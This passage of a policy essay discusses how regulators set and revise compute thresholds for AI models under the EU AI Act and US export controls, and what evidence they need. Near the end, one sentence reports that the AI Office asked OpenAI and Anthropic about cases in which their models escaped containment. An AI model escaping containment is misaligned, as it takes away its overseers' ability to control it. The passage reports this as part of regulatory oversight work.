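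It could do this because the Act gives no compute figure for general-purpose models. But it can't use guidance to replace the 10²⁵ figure in Article 51, and it can't easily stretch "training" to cover the computing a finished model does for a customer. Ansari observes that even the study by Erben and colleagues, the most detailed defence of the EU threshold, leaves enforcement at the inference stage unresolved.

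Guidance also gives companies less protection than it seems to, because an agency can change its interpretation after a company has built a business on it. Data centre operators found this in November 2026, when BIS began to require licences for business that its old opinions on renting had not restricted.

### Decisions about single products

Designating individual models lets a regulator correct errors in how a threshold classifies them without changing the threshold. Recital 111 of the EU AI Act describes designation as a complement to the threshold. For example, *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* proposes that the Commission designate the protein model ESM3, which it could do without also lowering the threshold for every chatbot.

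This makes designation useful alongside a higher threshold. If the Commission raised the threshold to 10²⁶, it could still designate the few models below it that caused concern. But each decision takes work, and the Commission's evaluation unit had only 36 staff when the Commission's enforcement powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). If Kumar and Manning's forecast is right, about two models per staff member already exceed the present threshold, not counting any dangerous models below it. The scientific panel can alert the Commission to dangerous models below the threshold, but the Commission appointed the panel's members only in June 2026, ten months after developers' duties began to apply.

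Export licences are the American counterpart. They allow officials to consider the buyer and the product together, so an outdated threshold does less harm. But licensing creates delay and uncertainty. H200s first reached China seven months after BIS began to consider applications case by case. Unless officials publish their reasons for granting a licence, the recipient's competitors can't be sure what they would need to do to get one.

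### Definitions that expire

An expiry date forces the government to decide whether a rule is still worth having. When an agency renews a rule, as BIS did with its 2020 control on geospatial software, it can also correct the wording, but extending the same text for another year takes much less effort.

In the EU, by contrast, the Commission's power to amend the threshold renews by default. It runs for five years from August 2024, then for another five unless Parliament or the Council objects at least three months before the first term ends. The Commission must report on the power nine months before that term ends, by about November 2028. If the current trend continues, the largest training runs will by then be nearly a thousand times larger than in August 2024.

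An expiry date suits a narrow rule that restricts a particular method, because losing it would do limited harm. It is riskier for a rule on the most dangerous models. If legislators could not agree on a new definition, the country would have none, and a company that disliked the rule could make it lapse just by delaying the renewal.

### Why thresholds tend to rise

Every change to the MTOPS limits raised them, and the governments that want to change the EU threshold want to raise it too. Companies just above a limit know what it costs them and have good reason to complain, while few people have a comparable interest in lowering one. Regulators may also prefer a higher limit because it gives them fewer models to examine. Even Erben and colleagues, who have no product to sell, would lower the threshold only as a last resort.

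Some of these increases are justified. A limit that covers ordinary office servers wastes time, and so may a systemic-risk threshold that covers GPT-4 in 2026. But regulators can spot a threshold that is too low more easily than one that is too high. Developers must notify the Commission about models above the threshold, so officials can easily tell when the list has become too long. They receive no notice about a model trained with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, even if it is more capable than half the models on the list.

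American chip controls are the main exception. In October 2023 BIS tightened its limits because it could point to two chips, the A800 and H800, that the old definition had missed. A regulator could look for similar evidence that its threshold is too high, for instance by testing a few models just below it every six months. If those models regularly matched the ones above the threshold, that would be as good a reason to lower it as a long list of harmless models is to raise it.

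Even when experts make the decision, somebody still has to choose how much risk to accept, and the process isn't always faster. In May 2023, the EU asked its standards organisations for technical standards on high-risk AI systems. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that they missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and that the first standard came out only in October 2026. An elected legislature is more accountable for its choices but has less time for the details. The division of work in Article 51(3) is therefore reasonable, since the legislators chose the purpose and kept a veto while the Commission sets the threshold. Its main defect is that nobody has to explain a decision to leave the threshold unchanged. Requiring the Commission to publish such an explanation every six months would fix that without making the threshold less predictable.

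### The information a regulator needs

To update a compute threshold well, officials need several kinds of evidence, and they produce very little of it themselves.

| Question | Who has the evidence | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| How much compute did each model use? | Developers; partly the firms that rent out chips | Developers report their own figures |
| How much less compute does a given ability need each year? | Developers | Experiments at full scale are extremely expensive |
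| What can models near the threshold do? | Developers and outside evaluators | Results depend on the test setup and inference budget |
| How often do models above the threshold cause harm? | Developers, users and victims | Harm may appear long after release |
| How many models can officials examine? | The regulator | The answer depends on how thorough each examination is |

Developers appear in four of the five rows, and they gain or lose from the answers. Outsiders know little. Erben and colleagues based much of their advice on limited data and informal conversations with people at AI companies. Among the developers of recent reasoning models, only DeepSeek had published detailed information about its training methods and how it divided its compute. Erben and colleagues also say they would probably have made different recommendations a year earlier.

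Regulators can check some of what developers tell them. Erben and colleagues would require two estimates of training compute, one from hardware records and one from the model's size and data, and would investigate any model that performed unusually well for its reported compute. The performance check would flag both developers that under-reported their compute and developers that had found a better method, and the regulator needs to know about both.

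Chip rental firms are another source, because their billing records already include the type of chip and the hours used. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that software using signals such as power and network traffic has recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy. However, nobody has systematically tested this software against customers who try to disguise their work, and it is less accurate when a customer divides the training among several firms.

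An open letter to EU leaders in November 2026, which Uuk summarises, argues that the EU should build its own capacity to verify claims about compute and test results. The AI Office, which enforces these rules for the Commission, has already begun using its powers to request information. With questions from the scientific panel, it has asked OpenAI and Anthropic about every case in which their models escaped containment and what they changed afterwards. It could also ask how much compute their latest training methods save. Officials would need that figure to decide whether to raise or lower the threshold, but they now have to infer it from published models, which may be well behind the companies' internal ones.
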